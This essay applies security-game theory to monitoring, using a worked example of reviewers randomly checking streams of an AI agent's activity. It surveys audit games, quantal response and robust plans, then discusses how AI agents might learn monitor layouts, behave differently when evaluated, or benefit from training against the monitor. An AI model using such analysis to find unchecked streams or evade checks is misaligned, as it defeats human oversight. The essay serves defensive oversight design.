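Choosing at random is not enough by itself, since equal odds do worse than a reviewer who never leaves stream 1. As with the live and test streams earlier, the best odds come from equalising the attacker's gain. As long as one stream offers more than the others, the attacker will go there, and the company can reduce its loss by moving some checks to that stream from one that offers less. This stops working when the streams worth checking all offer the same gain, *v*. For streams 1 and 2 that means

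60(1 − *c*₁) = 30(1 − *c*₂) = *v*

so *c*₁ = 1 − *v*/60 and *c*₂ = 1 − *v*/30. With one reviewer the two probabilities add up to 1, which gives *v* = 20, *c*₁ = 2/3 and *c*₂ = 1/3.

Stream 3 goes unchecked because an attacker gains only 20 there even without checks, no more than from either of the other two streams. Checking it would mean taking checks from stream 1 or stream 2, which would raise the attacker's gain there above 20. No other odds can push the loss below 20, because the reviewer would have to check stream 1 more than two-thirds of the time and stream 2 more than one-third of the time, which is more than one reviewer can do. Korzhyk and colleagues give a similar example, in which one guard covers three targets with probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

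A small stream is safe to ignore only while it stays small. If stream 3 grew to 24, the best check probabilities would be about 64, 27 and 9 per cent, and the loss would be just under 22. With stream 3 at its original size and two reviewers on different streams, the best probabilities would be 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2, and the loss would fall to 10. With a single reviewer who caught only 80 per cent of the attacks on the stream under review, the best probabilities would be 3/4, 1/4 and 0, and the loss would be 24.

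As before, the draw has to stay secret. An attacker who learned each draw would gain 30 when the reviewer was on stream 1 and 60 otherwise, an average of 40. A leaked random schedule is therefore worse than an openly fixed one.

### If the attacker isn't watching

Some attackers won't or can't study the odds of being checked. The two sides then in effect move at the same time, and the usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. The defender's strategy in this solution can differ from the one that is best against an attacker who studies the odds first, which is a problem for a defender who doesn't know whether anyone is watching.

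Korzhyk and colleagues show that this problem often disappears in security games. Suppose the attacker hits one target, and a defender who can check a group of targets together can also check just some of them. Then every strategy that is best for a defender who commits is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. If there are several Nash equilibria, the defender can safely play the strategy from any of them, because it also forms an equilibrium with the attacker's strategy from any other. The reviewer in the example checks one stream at a time, so the condition on groups holds, and checking the streams with probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0 is right whether or not the attacker is watching.

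The proof depends on the fact that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available gain. The size of the defender's own losses therefore does not affect the choice of odds. For example, suppose stream 2 holds customer data and the company would lose 90 from an unchecked attack there, while the attacker would still gain only 30. The best odds remain 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

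The company's expected loss does change. An attacker who sees the odds is indifferent between the streams, and by the tie-breaking rule hits stream 1 or 3, for a loss of 20. If the company moves one percentage point of checks from stream 1 to stream 2, the attacker strictly prefers stream 1, and the loss is 20.6. In one equilibrium of the simultaneous game, the attacker chooses stream 1 with probability 0.6 and stream 2 with probability 0.4, and the company loses 36 on average. Commitment helps here without changing the odds, because it lets the company influence which stream the attacker chooses.

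This steering depends on knowing what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to hurt the company will target stream 2, where the expected loss is 60. A company with no confidence in its estimate of the attacker's gains could instead minimise its own worst expected loss by checking streams 1 and 2 with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. It would then lose no more than 36 on average, whatever the attacker wanted. That seems the safer choice for AI agents, whose aims are usually obscure.

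The two models can disagree when checks come in fixed bundles, as when air marshals must fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a game with four targets, in which one guard covers either the first two or the last two. The defender does far better if the attack falls on the first target rather than the second. A defender who commits covers each pair half the time, which leaves the first target slightly exposed and draws the attacker to it. In the simultaneous game, the attacker would never choose the second pair, so the defender always guards the first pair and the attacker hits the second target. The defender's payoff is 9.5 with commitment and −2 in the simultaneous game. A similar problem could arise if a monitoring team had to read two streams together because they shared a log.

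When an attacker can hit several targets at once, the defender's best strategy to commit to in advance may not be a Nash strategy of the game in which both sides move simultaneously. In one example, checking a very sensitive target barely reduces the damage once an attack has happened, but the prospect of a check may deter the attacker. A defender who commits in advance checks that target two-thirds of the time. In the simultaneous game, the defender never checks it and the attacker always hits it. Korzhyk and colleagues also generated 1,000 random games for each of many settings. With bundled checks, the best committed strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 per cent of games when there was a single attack, but often failed when there were two or three.

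### Inspection games and the option to comply

The attacker in the stream example always attacks, but many of the people and agents a company checks would follow the rules if they expected no net gain from breaking them. *Inspection games* let the inspected party choose to comply. The classic application is arms control, where an inspector with few visits has to verify that a state is keeping to a treaty. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir surveyed the field in a 2002 handbook chapter.

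Suppose a contractor runs agents for a company and may skip a required safety test. The contractor gains 10 by skipping it undetected and loses 40 if caught. Each check costs the company 1, and each missed violation costs it 20. If both sides move at once, the company checks 20 per cent of the time, which makes the contractor indifferent between running the test and skipping it. The contractor skips the test 5 per cent of the time, which makes the company indifferent between checking and not checking. The company's expected cost is 1.

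If the company instead announces that it will check 21 per cent of the time, and is believed, the contractor loses 0.5 on average by skipping the test. The contractor therefore complies, even though the rate of checking has hardly changed, and the company pays only for its checks, at an average cost of 0.21. This argues for publishing the odds of review while keeping secret which work will be checked, at least when the people being checked have something to lose.

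### Audit games and the price of punishment

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) lets the defender choose the penalty, which was fixed in the contractor example. The defender is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patient records without a good reason. It sets the probability of auditing each target and a single punishment level *x*, which offenders suffer only if an audit catches them. Outsiders such as journalists or the government discover the violations that audits miss, and these harm the hospital more than the ones it catches itself.

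Blocki and colleagues also subtract an amount proportional to the punishment level *x* from the hospital's payoff, whether or not the hospital catches anyone, because heavy fines create a fearful workplace and lower productivity. Without this subtraction, the hospital could threaten enormous penalties and audit very little.

A penalty of 20 changes the best odds of checking the three streams to about 57, 30 and 13 per cent, so stream 3 now gets some checks. The attacker's expected gain falls from 20 to about 15, and the company's expected loss falls to about 17, plus the cost of maintaining the penalty. With a penalty of 75 and odds of 47, 30 and 23 per cent, the attacker loses on average whichever stream it targets, so a single reviewer is enough to deter a rational attacker.

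Such deterrence could work on employees and contractors, but much less well on a foreign state whose staff are out of reach. It is unclear what would count as a penalty for an AI agent. Withdrawing its permissions might deter an agent that needs them later, but would do little to deter one that only wants to finish the current task. The plain security game may therefore be the more cautious model for agents.

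Adding the penalty makes the game much harder to solve, because the attacker's expected punishment is *x* times the audit probability, and the defender chooses both. For a fixed *x* the problem is an ordinary linear programme. But the defender's result can rise and fall several times as *x* increases, so a simple search may settle on the wrong value. Blocki and colleagues avoid this problem by using the fact that, at the best solution, each target either gets no audits or is exactly as attractive to the attacker as the one they hit. That leaves a manageable number of cases, and solving each in turn gets as close as desired to the best answer in a reasonable time. The paper is theoretical and includes no tests on audit data. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the method to several auditors, who may have different responsibilities, as when managers audit only their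 own staff. It also allows a separate punishment for each target.

### Which alerts should a small team read?

Reviewers often choose among individual alerts instead of whole streams. Reading the most suspicious alerts first makes sense when nobody is manipulating the scores, but an adversary who knows the order can choose an attack whose alerts rank too low for reviewers to reach.

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) models the problem as a game played over many periods. In each period, ordinary activity produces false alerts of several types. The attacker sees how many alerts of each type are waiting and chooses attacks within a budget. These attacks add more alerts. The defender sees only the totals and decides how many alerts of each type to read. The attacker knows the defender's policy and all its past choices, but not its random choice in the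 current period. The defender detects an attack by reading any one of its alerts.

The defender picks alerts of a given type at random, so an attack that triggers more of them is more likely to be caught. If 100 alerts of one type are waiting and the team reads 20, it misses an attack that caused one of them 80 per cent of the time, and an attack that caused four about 40 per cent of the time. The best policy therefore depends on how many alerts of each type are waiting, as well as on how serious each type looks.

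The game has far too many possible policies to list. Tong and colleagues start with a few for each side and solve that small game. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find a good reply for each side. They add these replies to the game and repeat until neither side gains much from a new reply. This took fewer than 15 rounds in their experiments.

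They tested the method in two simulations. One used recorded network traffic and Suricata, a free program that detects intrusions. They scaled up the false alerts to about 92,000 every half hour, to resemble a larger network. In one of the main tests, the defender could read 1,000 of these. The learned policy did 50 per cent better than dividing the reading evenly among the types of alert. Dividing it evenly did much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities, which an attacker can predict. Overestimating or underestimating the attack budget worsened the defender's result by only about 5 per cent.

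The other simulation was of credit card fraud and had far fewer alerts. The learned policy usually beat the other policies by at least 25 per cent against the strong attacker it was designed for. Two earlier game-theoretic methods sometimes did worse than dividing checks evenly, because they optimised each period separately. However, one of them beat the learned policy by 8 to 13 per cent against a *greedy* attacker, who chooses the most damaging attacks within its budget. A smarter attacker could make that method nearly 18 per cent worse. How much the choice of policy matters therefore depends partly on how rational the attacker is.

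These results support random, adaptive reading over a fixed order, but they come from simulations without human reviewers. The assumption that one alert is enough to reveal an attack also favors the defender. A tired analyst may read the right alert and dismiss it, and an AI agent's harmful action may look like normal work until someone reads the whole run. The method also can't help with attacks that raise no alerts, so Tong and colleagues had to leave out one of their eight types of network attack.

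### Many inspectors and many attacks

Larger organisations have several reviewers and may face several attacks at once. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (Dahan, Sela and Amin, 2017) studies this situation for gas and water pipelines. Each detector monitors a set of components that depends on its location, and these sets can overlap. The defender moves a limited number of detectors around at random to detect as many attacks as possible, while the attacker tries to maximise the number that go undetected.

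The expected share of attacks detected depends largely on two numbers: *n*, the smallest number of locations from which detectors could monitor every component, and *m*, the largest number of components of which no two can be monitored from the same location. The number *m* measures how far the attacker can spread out. If the defender has *b* detectors, fewer than *n*, and the attacker can make fewer than *m* attacks, the expected share detected in equilibrium is between *b*/*n* and *b*/*m* (or between *b*/*n* and 1, if *b*/*m* is larger than 1).

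Suppose a company keeps its agents' records in many overlapping stores. Five stores together hold everything, and there are five services, no two of which share a store. Then *n* and *m* are both 5, and two reviewers who rotate among the five stores, checking each two-fifths of the time, will detect exactly 40 per cent of attacks. To detect at least 75 per cent, the company needs four reviewers. If it took six stores to hold everything, two reviewers would detect between 33 and 40 per cent.

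Dahan and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the defender must give every component some chance of inspection. All the components in their model are worth the same, so the attacker would always prefer one that nobody inspects. Stream 3 got no checks in the example because it is too small to be worth attacking. Dahan and colleagues also find that the detection rate does not depend on the number of attacks, as long as there are fewer than *m*. The defender therefore doesn't need to know the attack budget exactly, although it was crucial in deciding which monitors to harden. In the pipeline model, each undetected attack adds one to the total, unlike the loss of monitors A and B.

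Like the basic stream example, this model assumes perfect and identical detectors. *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (McCann and Dahan, 2023) allows detectors of different quality, which is closer to a team that combines experts with cheap automated reviewers. It gives an exact solution to the game for cases where each component can be monitored from only one location, and an approximate method for other cases.

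### A proposal for AI oversight

In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, mentioned earlier, Kim, Choo, Neoh and Tambe of Harvard University treat AI oversight as a security game. They argue that AI safety work concentrates on models and neglects the people and institutions around them, whose incentives may conflict with the developer's. They make three proposals.

The first concerns feedback data, the human judgements about which of two answers is better that developers use to train language models. A dishonest rater can submit false judgements, and Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of such data noticeably changed a model's output. They want developers to commit to random audits that concentrate on the judgements with most influence on the model. They assume that the attacker knows the audit policy, which is meant to be cautious.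 Raters would rarely know the whole policy, but they might learn whose work tends to get a second look.

In the second proposal, the scarce resource is evaluators, who may be human experts or weaker AI models, and the targets are areas of use such as coding, medicine and law. Medical errors may be rarer than coding errors but much more harmful. The game would determine how much effort each area gets, and the evaluators would then attack the model in their area with the usual testing methods. Kim and colleagues suggest continuing this testing after release, which would make it similar to the reviewer example.

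The third is about deployment, where a company with several models of different cost and reliability has to decide which one handles each task. The targets are the tasks, and an "attack" is either a malicious input or an ordinary failure on a task assigned to a weaker model.

The paper reports no experiments and gives no numbers for any of the three games. Its argument relies on the theory of security games and their use in other fields, such as airport and port patrols. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some problems remain unsolved.

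| Proposal | Difficulties they list |
|---|---|
| Auditing feedback data | Estimating how much harm each corrupted judgement does, despite noise, collusion between raters and changing data; designing random audits that attackers can partly observe; finding out what can be guaranteed against weaker, more realistic attackers |
| Allocating evaluators | Measuring rare, extreme harm instead of average error; keeping up as models and adversaries adapt; comparing human and automated evaluators that make different kinds of mistakes; defining targets when tasks have many connected steps; learning how attackers behave from little data |
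| Deploying models | Making decisions in real time, probably over several stages; learning each model's risks during use; coping with an open-ended range of tasks and with failures that are subtle, delayed or caused by models interacting; learning the payoffs while already relying on them |

The payoffs look like the most serious of these problems, because wrong estimates of them can make the chosen odds of checking each stream badly wrong. Suppose the company believes that stream 3 is worth 20 when it is worth 40. The company will never check that stream, and an attacker who knows its true value will gain 40 there, twice the loss the company expected. With the right figure, the company would have checked stream 3 a third of the time and kept the loss below 27. Airports can at least list their terminals and roughly rank them, but a developer may not even know which kinds of harmful behaviour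 to list.

Treating ordinary failures as attacks can also increase losses. If failures are equally likely in all three streams and don't depend on what the reviewer checks, always checking stream 1 gives an average loss of 16.7, while the checking probabilities that work best against an attacker give 20. The third proposal would therefore make a company accept higher losses to guard against an attacker who, for many of its tasks, may not exist. The case for the first proposal is stronger, because a rater who deliberately corrupts data has good reason to learn which work gets checked.

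## How rational should the attacker be assumed to be?

The calculations so far all assume an attacker who makes no mistakes, which economists call *perfectly rational*. Here that means the defender knows what the attacker gains from each target, and the attacker calculates the expected gains correctly and always picks the target with the highest one. People often miscalculate or fail to pick the best target, and a defender can easily be wrong about what the attacker gains. How much these errors matter depends mostly on whether the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

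### When the assumption is safe

In the zero-sum version of the reviewer example, if the company checks the streams with probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0, it loses 20 wherever the attacker strikes. A confused attacker can't do more damage than a competent one, because the competent one already does the most damage the plan allows. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) proves a general version of this. In a zero-sum game, a defender who prepares for an attacker making slightly wrong choices arrives at the same plan as one who prepares for an attacker making perfect choices. The same holds for the interdiction models, because their attacker already picks the plan that hurts the operator most.

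Assuming that the attacker makes no mistakes leaves the defender worse off only if the defender could have exploited the mistakes the attacker does make. To find out how much worse off, the defender needs a model of those mistakes.

### Quantal response

The usual model is *quantal response*, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought into game theory in 1995 from older work on how individuals choose among options. A quantal attacker picks better targets more often, but not always:

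probability of attacking target *i* = exp(*λ* × gain from *i*) / (sum of exp(*λ* × gain) over all targets)

The gains are the attacker's expected gains, given the check probabilities. *λ* (lambda) measures how strongly the attacker favors higher gains. At *λ* = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as *λ* grows the choice approaches the perfectly rational one. How much more often the attacker picks one stream than another depends only on the difference between their gains. If one stream is worth 10 more than another, an attacker with *λ* = 0.1 picks it about 2.7 times as often, because exp(0.1 × 10) is about 2.7.

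If the reviewer always checks stream 1, the attacker's gains are 0, 30 and 20. The three exponentials are 1, 20.1 and 7.4, which gives probabilities of 3.5, 70.5 and 26 per cent. The company's expected loss is then 0.705 × 30 + 0.26 × 20, or about 26.4. The table compares this plan with two others.

| Check probabilities | Attacker's gains | Share of attacks on each stream (*λ* = 0.1) | Expected loss | Loss against a perfect attacker |
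|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 30, 20 | 3.5%, 70.5%, 26% | 26.4 | 30 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 18, 21, 20 | 28%, 38%, 34% | 19.8 | 21 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 20, 20, 20 | a third each | 20 | 20 |

An attacker with *λ* = 0.1 is careless, and under the second plan 62 per cent of attacks fall on a stream other than the most profitable one. The company gains only 0.2 by planning for this, and loses 21 if the attacker turns out to be more rational. It cannot gain more, because the second plan is, to within rounding, the best possible one against this attacker. In a zero-sum game like this one, the company may as well assume perfect rationality and not estimate *λ*.

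### When the attacker's mistakes hurt the defender

The argument fails outside zero-sum games, because a choice that is bad for the attacker may be even worse for the defender. In the earlier variant with customer data on stream 2, the company loses 90 from an unchecked attack on that stream, while the attacker gains only 30. The best odds against a perfectly rational attacker make the three streams equally attractive to the attacker, and the company's expected loss is 20 only if the attacker then picks the stream that is best for the company.

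A quantal attacker chooses equally rewarding targets with equal probability at every value of *λ*. A third of the attacks therefore fall on stream 2, where the expected loss is 60, and the company's average loss is 33.3. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Best Response* that this happens in general. If a plan leaves the attacker indifferent between several best targets, the standard calculation assumes the attacker picks the one that is best for the defender. Against a quantal attacker who is almost perfectly rational, the defender gets the average outcome across those targets.

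Korzhyk and colleagues point to the remedy of shifting the odds slightly to break the tie. This works only if the attacker notices slight differences. If the company moves one percentage point of checks from stream 1 to stream 2, it still has a loss of 32.7 against an attacker with *λ* = 0.1.

Ties arise in these games because the defender's best plan equalises the attacker's gains across targets. Rahman and colleagues studied the placement of decoys on two computer networks, using published scores for real software vulnerabilities. In one game, the best plan against a perfect attacker left five targets tied, and its calculated value was about half a point too high. In the other, nine targets tied and the value was roughly 17 points too high. Ties are likely in networks because many machines are interchangeable, and a monitoring system with many copies of the same log store would have the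 same weakness.

A plan designed for a quantal attacker did better than the standard plan in all 144 scenarios in which the defender had misjudged the attacker, and in all 25 settings of the game's other parameters, by between 46 and 175 per cent. It kept its advantage when the attacker made a different kind of random error or broke ties in the way that hurt the defender most. The simulations involved no people or real intruders, so they show how sensitive the standard plan is to its assumptions but not how attackers behave.

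Counterintuitively, they found that a moderately confused attacker, with *λ* near 0.5 on their scale, did the most damage to a well-prepared defender. The customer-data example shows a similar pattern. If the company knows what kind of attacker it faces and plans accordingly, it can keep its loss to 26.7 against a random attacker and 20 against a perfect one, but only to 29.4 against an attacker with *λ* = 0.1. The company can steer a perfect attacker away from the customer data, and it can guard that data full time against an attacker who ignores the odds, but neither strategy works well against one who takes the odds only partly into account.

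### Robust plans

A defender who doesn't trust any estimate of *λ* can limit the damage from the attacker's mistakes without predicting how often they happen. COBRA, a method by Pita and colleagues, does this by assuming that the attacker may choose any target whose expected gain is within a margin *ε* (epsilon) of the best one, and preparing for whichever of these is worst for the defender. It can also allow for attackers who have seen too little to know the true odds. If *ε* is 0, this is the perfect-rationality plan. If *ε* is large enough to include every target, it is the *maximin* plan, which makes the defender's worst outcome as good as possible without considering what the attacker wants.

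COBRA's weakness is that it doesn't account for attacker mistakes larger than *ε*. With *ε* = 5 in the customer-data example, the best plan makes stream 2 exactly 5 less attractive than stream 1, and the defender then ignores stream 2. If the attacker makes a slightly larger mistake than *ε* allows, the company loses 55 instead of the expected 23.3.

Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, replaced the edge with a slope. Their method, MATCH, imposes a condition on every target that the attacker might choose by mistake:

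defender's extra loss from the mistake ≤ *β* × attacker's own loss from the mistake

With *β* (beta) equal to 1, an attacker's mistake never hurts the defender more than it hurts the attacker. In the example, the company then checks streams 1 and 2 equally. The attacker's best choice is stream 1, where the attacker gains 30 and the company loses 30. If the attacker chooses stream 2 instead, the attacker gains 15 less and the company loses 15 more. A very large *β* produces the same plan as assuming perfect rationality, and *β* = 0 gives the same worst-case protection as maximin.

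| Plan | Check probabilities | Loss against a perfect attacker | Loss at *λ* = 0.1 | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 20 | 33.3 | 60 |
| COBRA, *ε* = 5 | 0.61, 0.39, 0 | 23.3 | 30.6 | 55 |
| Quantal response, *λ* = 0.1 | 0.54, 0.46, 0 | 27.6 | 29.4 | 48.6 |
| MATCH, *β* = 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 30 | 29.8 | 45 |
| Maximin | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 36 | 33.5 | 36 |

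The quantal plan has the lowest loss at *λ* = 0.1 because it was designed for that attacker. MATCH comes within half a point of it without an estimate of *λ*. The perfect-rationality plan is best only in the column that assumes a flawless attacker, and even there its loss of 20 depends on a favourable tie. Moving from the first row to the fourth raises the loss in that column by 10 and lowers the worst-case loss by 15. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how sure the company is of the attacker's competence and goals.

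### Putting probabilities on the attacker's goals

Quantal response and MATCH both rely on the defender's estimate of the attacker's gains, so neither helps much if that estimate is wrong. *Adversarial risk analysis*, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed in 2009, instead treats the attacker's goals and reasoning as unknown. The defender assigns probabilities to different goals, beliefs and ways of choosing. The ways of choosing can include perfect rationality and quantal response. The defender then works out what each possible attacker would do, combines the results into a forecast of how likely each attack is, and picks the plan with the lowest expected loss.

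Suppose the company in the customer-data example thinks there are two possible attackers, both of whom calculate perfectly. The first wants its own gain, which is 60, 30 or 20 depending on the stream. The second wants to hurt the company and values the streams at 60, 90 and 20. Under the original odds, the company loses 20 to the first attacker and 60 to the second. Under the maximin odds, it loses 36 to either. The original odds are therefore better only if the probability of facing the first attacker is above 60 per cent, and the maximin odds are better below that. At any probability, no plan in between does better than both.

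The calculation is easy, but the 60 per cent threshold shows how much the decision depends on the initial judgement. A company that is 70 per cent sure it faces the first attacker will keep the original odds, for an expected loss of 32, but will lose 60 if it is wrong. Brown and colleagues had doubts about civilian planners' ability to estimate an enemy's intentions, and those doubts apply fully here. Still, a company that writes its probabilities down can at least see which of them would change the decision. The perfect-rationality plan also includes a guess about the attacker's goals, with a probability of 100 per cent.

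### How people attack in the laboratory

Between 2010 and 2013, researchers at the University of Southern California and their partners tested most of these plans on people. Their games imitated security at Los Angeles airport. Eight doors or gates represented the eight terminals, and three guards protected them. A player chose one door to attack, winning points if it was unguarded and losing points if it was guarded. The screen showed the rewards and penalties for both sides and, in most versions, the probability of a guard at each door. Players earned more money for better scores.

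Pita and colleagues ran the first of these studies with 218 people, who played 2,960 games. They used four payoff tables, one zero-sum and three designed so that small mistakes by the attacker would hurt the defender. On the first of those three, the perfect-rationality plan was expected to earn the defender an average of +0.39 points. When players saw the exact odds, it averaged −2.19, which was worse than maximin, because only one player in eight picked the door that a perfectly rational attacker would have chosen. A version of COBRA scored −0.33. That version also assumed that players partly expect guards to be spread evenly, so its better score can't be attributed entirely to its tolerance of mistakes.

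The perfect-rationality plan beat all the others in one case, when players knew the odds and used the table where mistakes did the least harm. Pita and colleagues then tried another setting of COBRA on 40 new players and got −1.35 against −1.5. This is weak evidence because they chose the setting after seeing the first results. The original loss also shows that extra caution can hurt the defender when it guards against the wrong mistakes.

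In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), which extends a 2011 paper, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues tested quantal response with workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They used seven payoff tables with ten plans each, and at least 80 people played each combination. The quantal plans beat the perfect-rationality plan on six tables, maximin on all seven and COBRA on five. The differences on the remaining tables were too small to be reliable. The quantal plans also did better overall than plans based on prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people exaggerate small probabilities and feel losses more than gains.

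The sharp cutoff at COBRA's margin caused some of its defeats. On one payoff table, it left a target almost unguarded because attacking it carried a reward of only 1 and a penalty of 10, which put the target outside the margin. About 10 per cent of players attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points for each successful attack.

Quantal response was no better than perfect rationality at predicting the most popular target, and both got about two-thirds of individual choices wrong. But quantal response predicted the spread of choices over all eight targets far more accurately, and a defender dividing guards among targets needs to know that spread. Yang and colleagues also noticed that people are drawn to the target with the fewest guards. They compared plans on four further tables. On two of these, more than 10 per cent of players attacked the least guarded target, and losing that target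 would have hurt the defender badly. Adding weight for this attraction improved the plan on those two tables and made no clear difference on the others. In the reviewer example, the least guarded stream is the smallest, so the attraction would do little harm.

The next study reversed the ranking. In 2012, the developers of MATCH ran 8,823 games with 363 people on 104 payoff tables. With *β* fixed at 1, MATCH did at least as well as the quantal plan on over 90 per cent of the tables, even though Pita and colleagues had tuned the quantal plan to data. It looked as if modelling the attacker's psychology might be wasted effort.

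### A better model of human choice

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, argued that the random part of quantal response was right and the expected gains were wrong. People may not multiply rewards by probabilities in their heads. In *subjective utility quantal response*, the attacker scores each target with a simple weighted sum:

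score = *w*₁ × (check probability) + *w*₂ × (reward if unchecked) + *w*₃ × (penalty if checked)

The score replaces *λ* × gain in the quantal formula. The penalty is a negative number, so a positive *w*₃ means that larger penalties deter people. From the choices of 33 people in ten games, Nguyen and colleagues estimated weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. By these figures, checking a target ten percentage points more often deters people as much as cutting its reward by about 2.7 points. The new model's forecasts fitted the observed choices on 51 of 100 payoff tables, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response.

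Nguyen and colleagues then tested a plan based on this model against rival plans, using 22 payoff tables for each comparison. In all, 547 people played 11,102 games. The results table counts only statistically significant differences as wins.

| Players and game | Rival plan | New plan better | No clear difference | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
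| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH with the same scores and a tuned *β* | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | Perfect rationality | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | MATCH | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were 27 serving or former members of an elite unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps. They were somewhat more rational than the online workers, with an estimated *λ* of 0.91 against 0.77, but still far from perfectly rational. The perfect-rationality plan did worse than the new plan on every table, though not always by a significant margin. If the gains in the reviewer example were rescaled so that the largest was 10, as in these experiments, *λ* = 0.1 would become 0.6, a little below the figure for the online workers.

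The second row of the table matters more than the first because it shows that the two plans are hard to tell apart once MATCH uses the same scores and a well-chosen *β*. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from knowing what people look at, which a defender can use in either kind of plan. The last two rows show that the weights don't transfer perfectly from a small game to a large one. Nguyen and colleagues needed 388 observed choices to re-estimate them for 24 targets, and a company will rarely have seen that many attacks on its monitoring system.

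The sequence of winners also calls for some caution, because the studies share several researchers and the newest method came out ahead in each one. Nguyen and colleagues picked payoff tables on which the competing plans differed, which helps tell the plans apart but exaggerates how much the choice would matter on a typical table. In the two latest studies, the researchers excluded anyone who missed an obviously best target, so the remaining players were probably more careful than the full group. These caveats don't change the finding that the perfect-rationality plan did badly against students, online workers and intelligence officers. But the games gave players a full list of payoffs and asked for one choice, with a few dollars at stake. An intruder who spends months on a single target has more time to correct mistakes, and may also be wrong about the payoffs.

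### What changes when the attacker is an AI agent

All the players in these experiments were people, so the estimates apply most directly to human outsiders and insiders who choose their own targets. An AI agent may make different mistakes. *Quantal response* assumes that a mistake is always less likely if it loses more expected gain, which is plausible for a person who scans a list and has a rough sense of the stakes. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues) cites research in which language models did well on hard reasoning problems yet failed at simple manipulations of words, or did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of input. An agent with such uneven skills might calculate expected gains perfectly in one format and get them badly wrong in another, and a single *λ* would not describe its behavior in either.

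People's mistakes also partly cancel out, because different people make different ones. Copies of the same model, given the same information, may all make the same choice. In the customer-data example, the quantal plan keeps the average loss to 29.4, but if every copy of an agent prefers stream 2, the average loss rises to 48.6. Averages over a varied population are therefore less reassuring when the attackers are copies, and the worst-case column of the table matters more.

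Uncertainty about the attacker's goals is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. An agent's gains may change with every new task, and if the assumed gains are wrong, a formula that models the attacker's random mistakes will give precise but useless probabilities. For agents whose aims nobody understands, maximin or MATCH with a small *β* seems like a better starting point, because their outcomes depend less on what the attacker wants.

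AI agents are in one respect easier to study than people, because a developer can run an agent thousands of times in a simulated version of the game, at little cost, and record what it does under each set of check probabilities. That would supply far more data than Nguyen and colleagues had. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety* suggests learning attacker models from red teams and from logs of attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and lists this among the unsolved problems. Such data would show only how agents behave when someone is testing them. The weights would also need re-estimating for each new model, as they did when the online workers moved from 8 targets to 24.

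## What should the attacker be assumed to know?

An attacker who calculates perfectly can still choose badly when working from wrong information. In most of the laboratory games above, players could see the check probabilities on a screen. A real attacker has to find them out and may only partly succeed, so the defender needs to make assumptions about what the attacker knows as well as how well they reason.

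### Four kinds of knowledge

*Layout* is which monitors exist, what each can read, and which can take over from another. *Strategy* is the policy the defender follows, such as the odds of checking each stream. The *schedule* is what that policy produces on a given day, such as a reviewer on stream 2 this afternoon. *Results* are the outcomes of earlier attempts, including which ones raised an alert. Knowing a day's schedule is useless to an attacker the next day, but knowing the layout may help for months because a company may need that long to change it.

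| Attacker | Layout | Strategy | Today's schedule | Results of earlier attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Partly, from public sources | Slowly, by watching | Rarely | Only what the company's reaction gives away |
| Former employee | Yes, as of the last day at work | Yes, as of the last day at work | No | Up to the last day at work |
| Insider | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | Often |
| AI agent | Whatever its tools and training data reach | Partly | Perhaps, if a check leaves traces it can see | Rarely from memory, perhaps through training |

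The entries are rough and will differ between companies. Former employees deserve more attention than they usually get, because even if a company cancels their passwords on their last day, they still know the system's layout, which will probably stay the same for years.

An AI agent is the hardest attacker to classify. One that repairs a company's software may be able to read the monitors' code and learn the layout as an insider would, while a copy of the same model in a closed test environment sees none of it. Most agents start each run without any memory of the last one, but training can have a similar effect. If a developer trains a model against the same monitor that will watch it in use, training favours behaviour that the monitor doesn't flag, so the model may benefit from thousands of earlier attempts that it doesn't remember. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*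 also cites research on *situational awareness*, in which models behave differently under evaluation than in real use. Such a model has some knowledge of the schedule, since it can partly tell when someone is watching.

### The case for assuming full knowledge

In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can replace a stolen key much faster than a cipher that everyone has learned to use. *Kerckhoffs's principle* allows a design to be kept secret, as long as its security doesn't depend on that secrecy.

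In a monitoring system with random checks, the random choice of what to check each day is the closest thing to a cipher's secret key, but keeping it secret gives less protection. A good cipher has so many possible keys that knowing the design hardly helps an attacker, whereas a reviewer picking one of three streams has only three options. And a monitor that can't detect one kind of harmful action will miss it whichever stream is picked.

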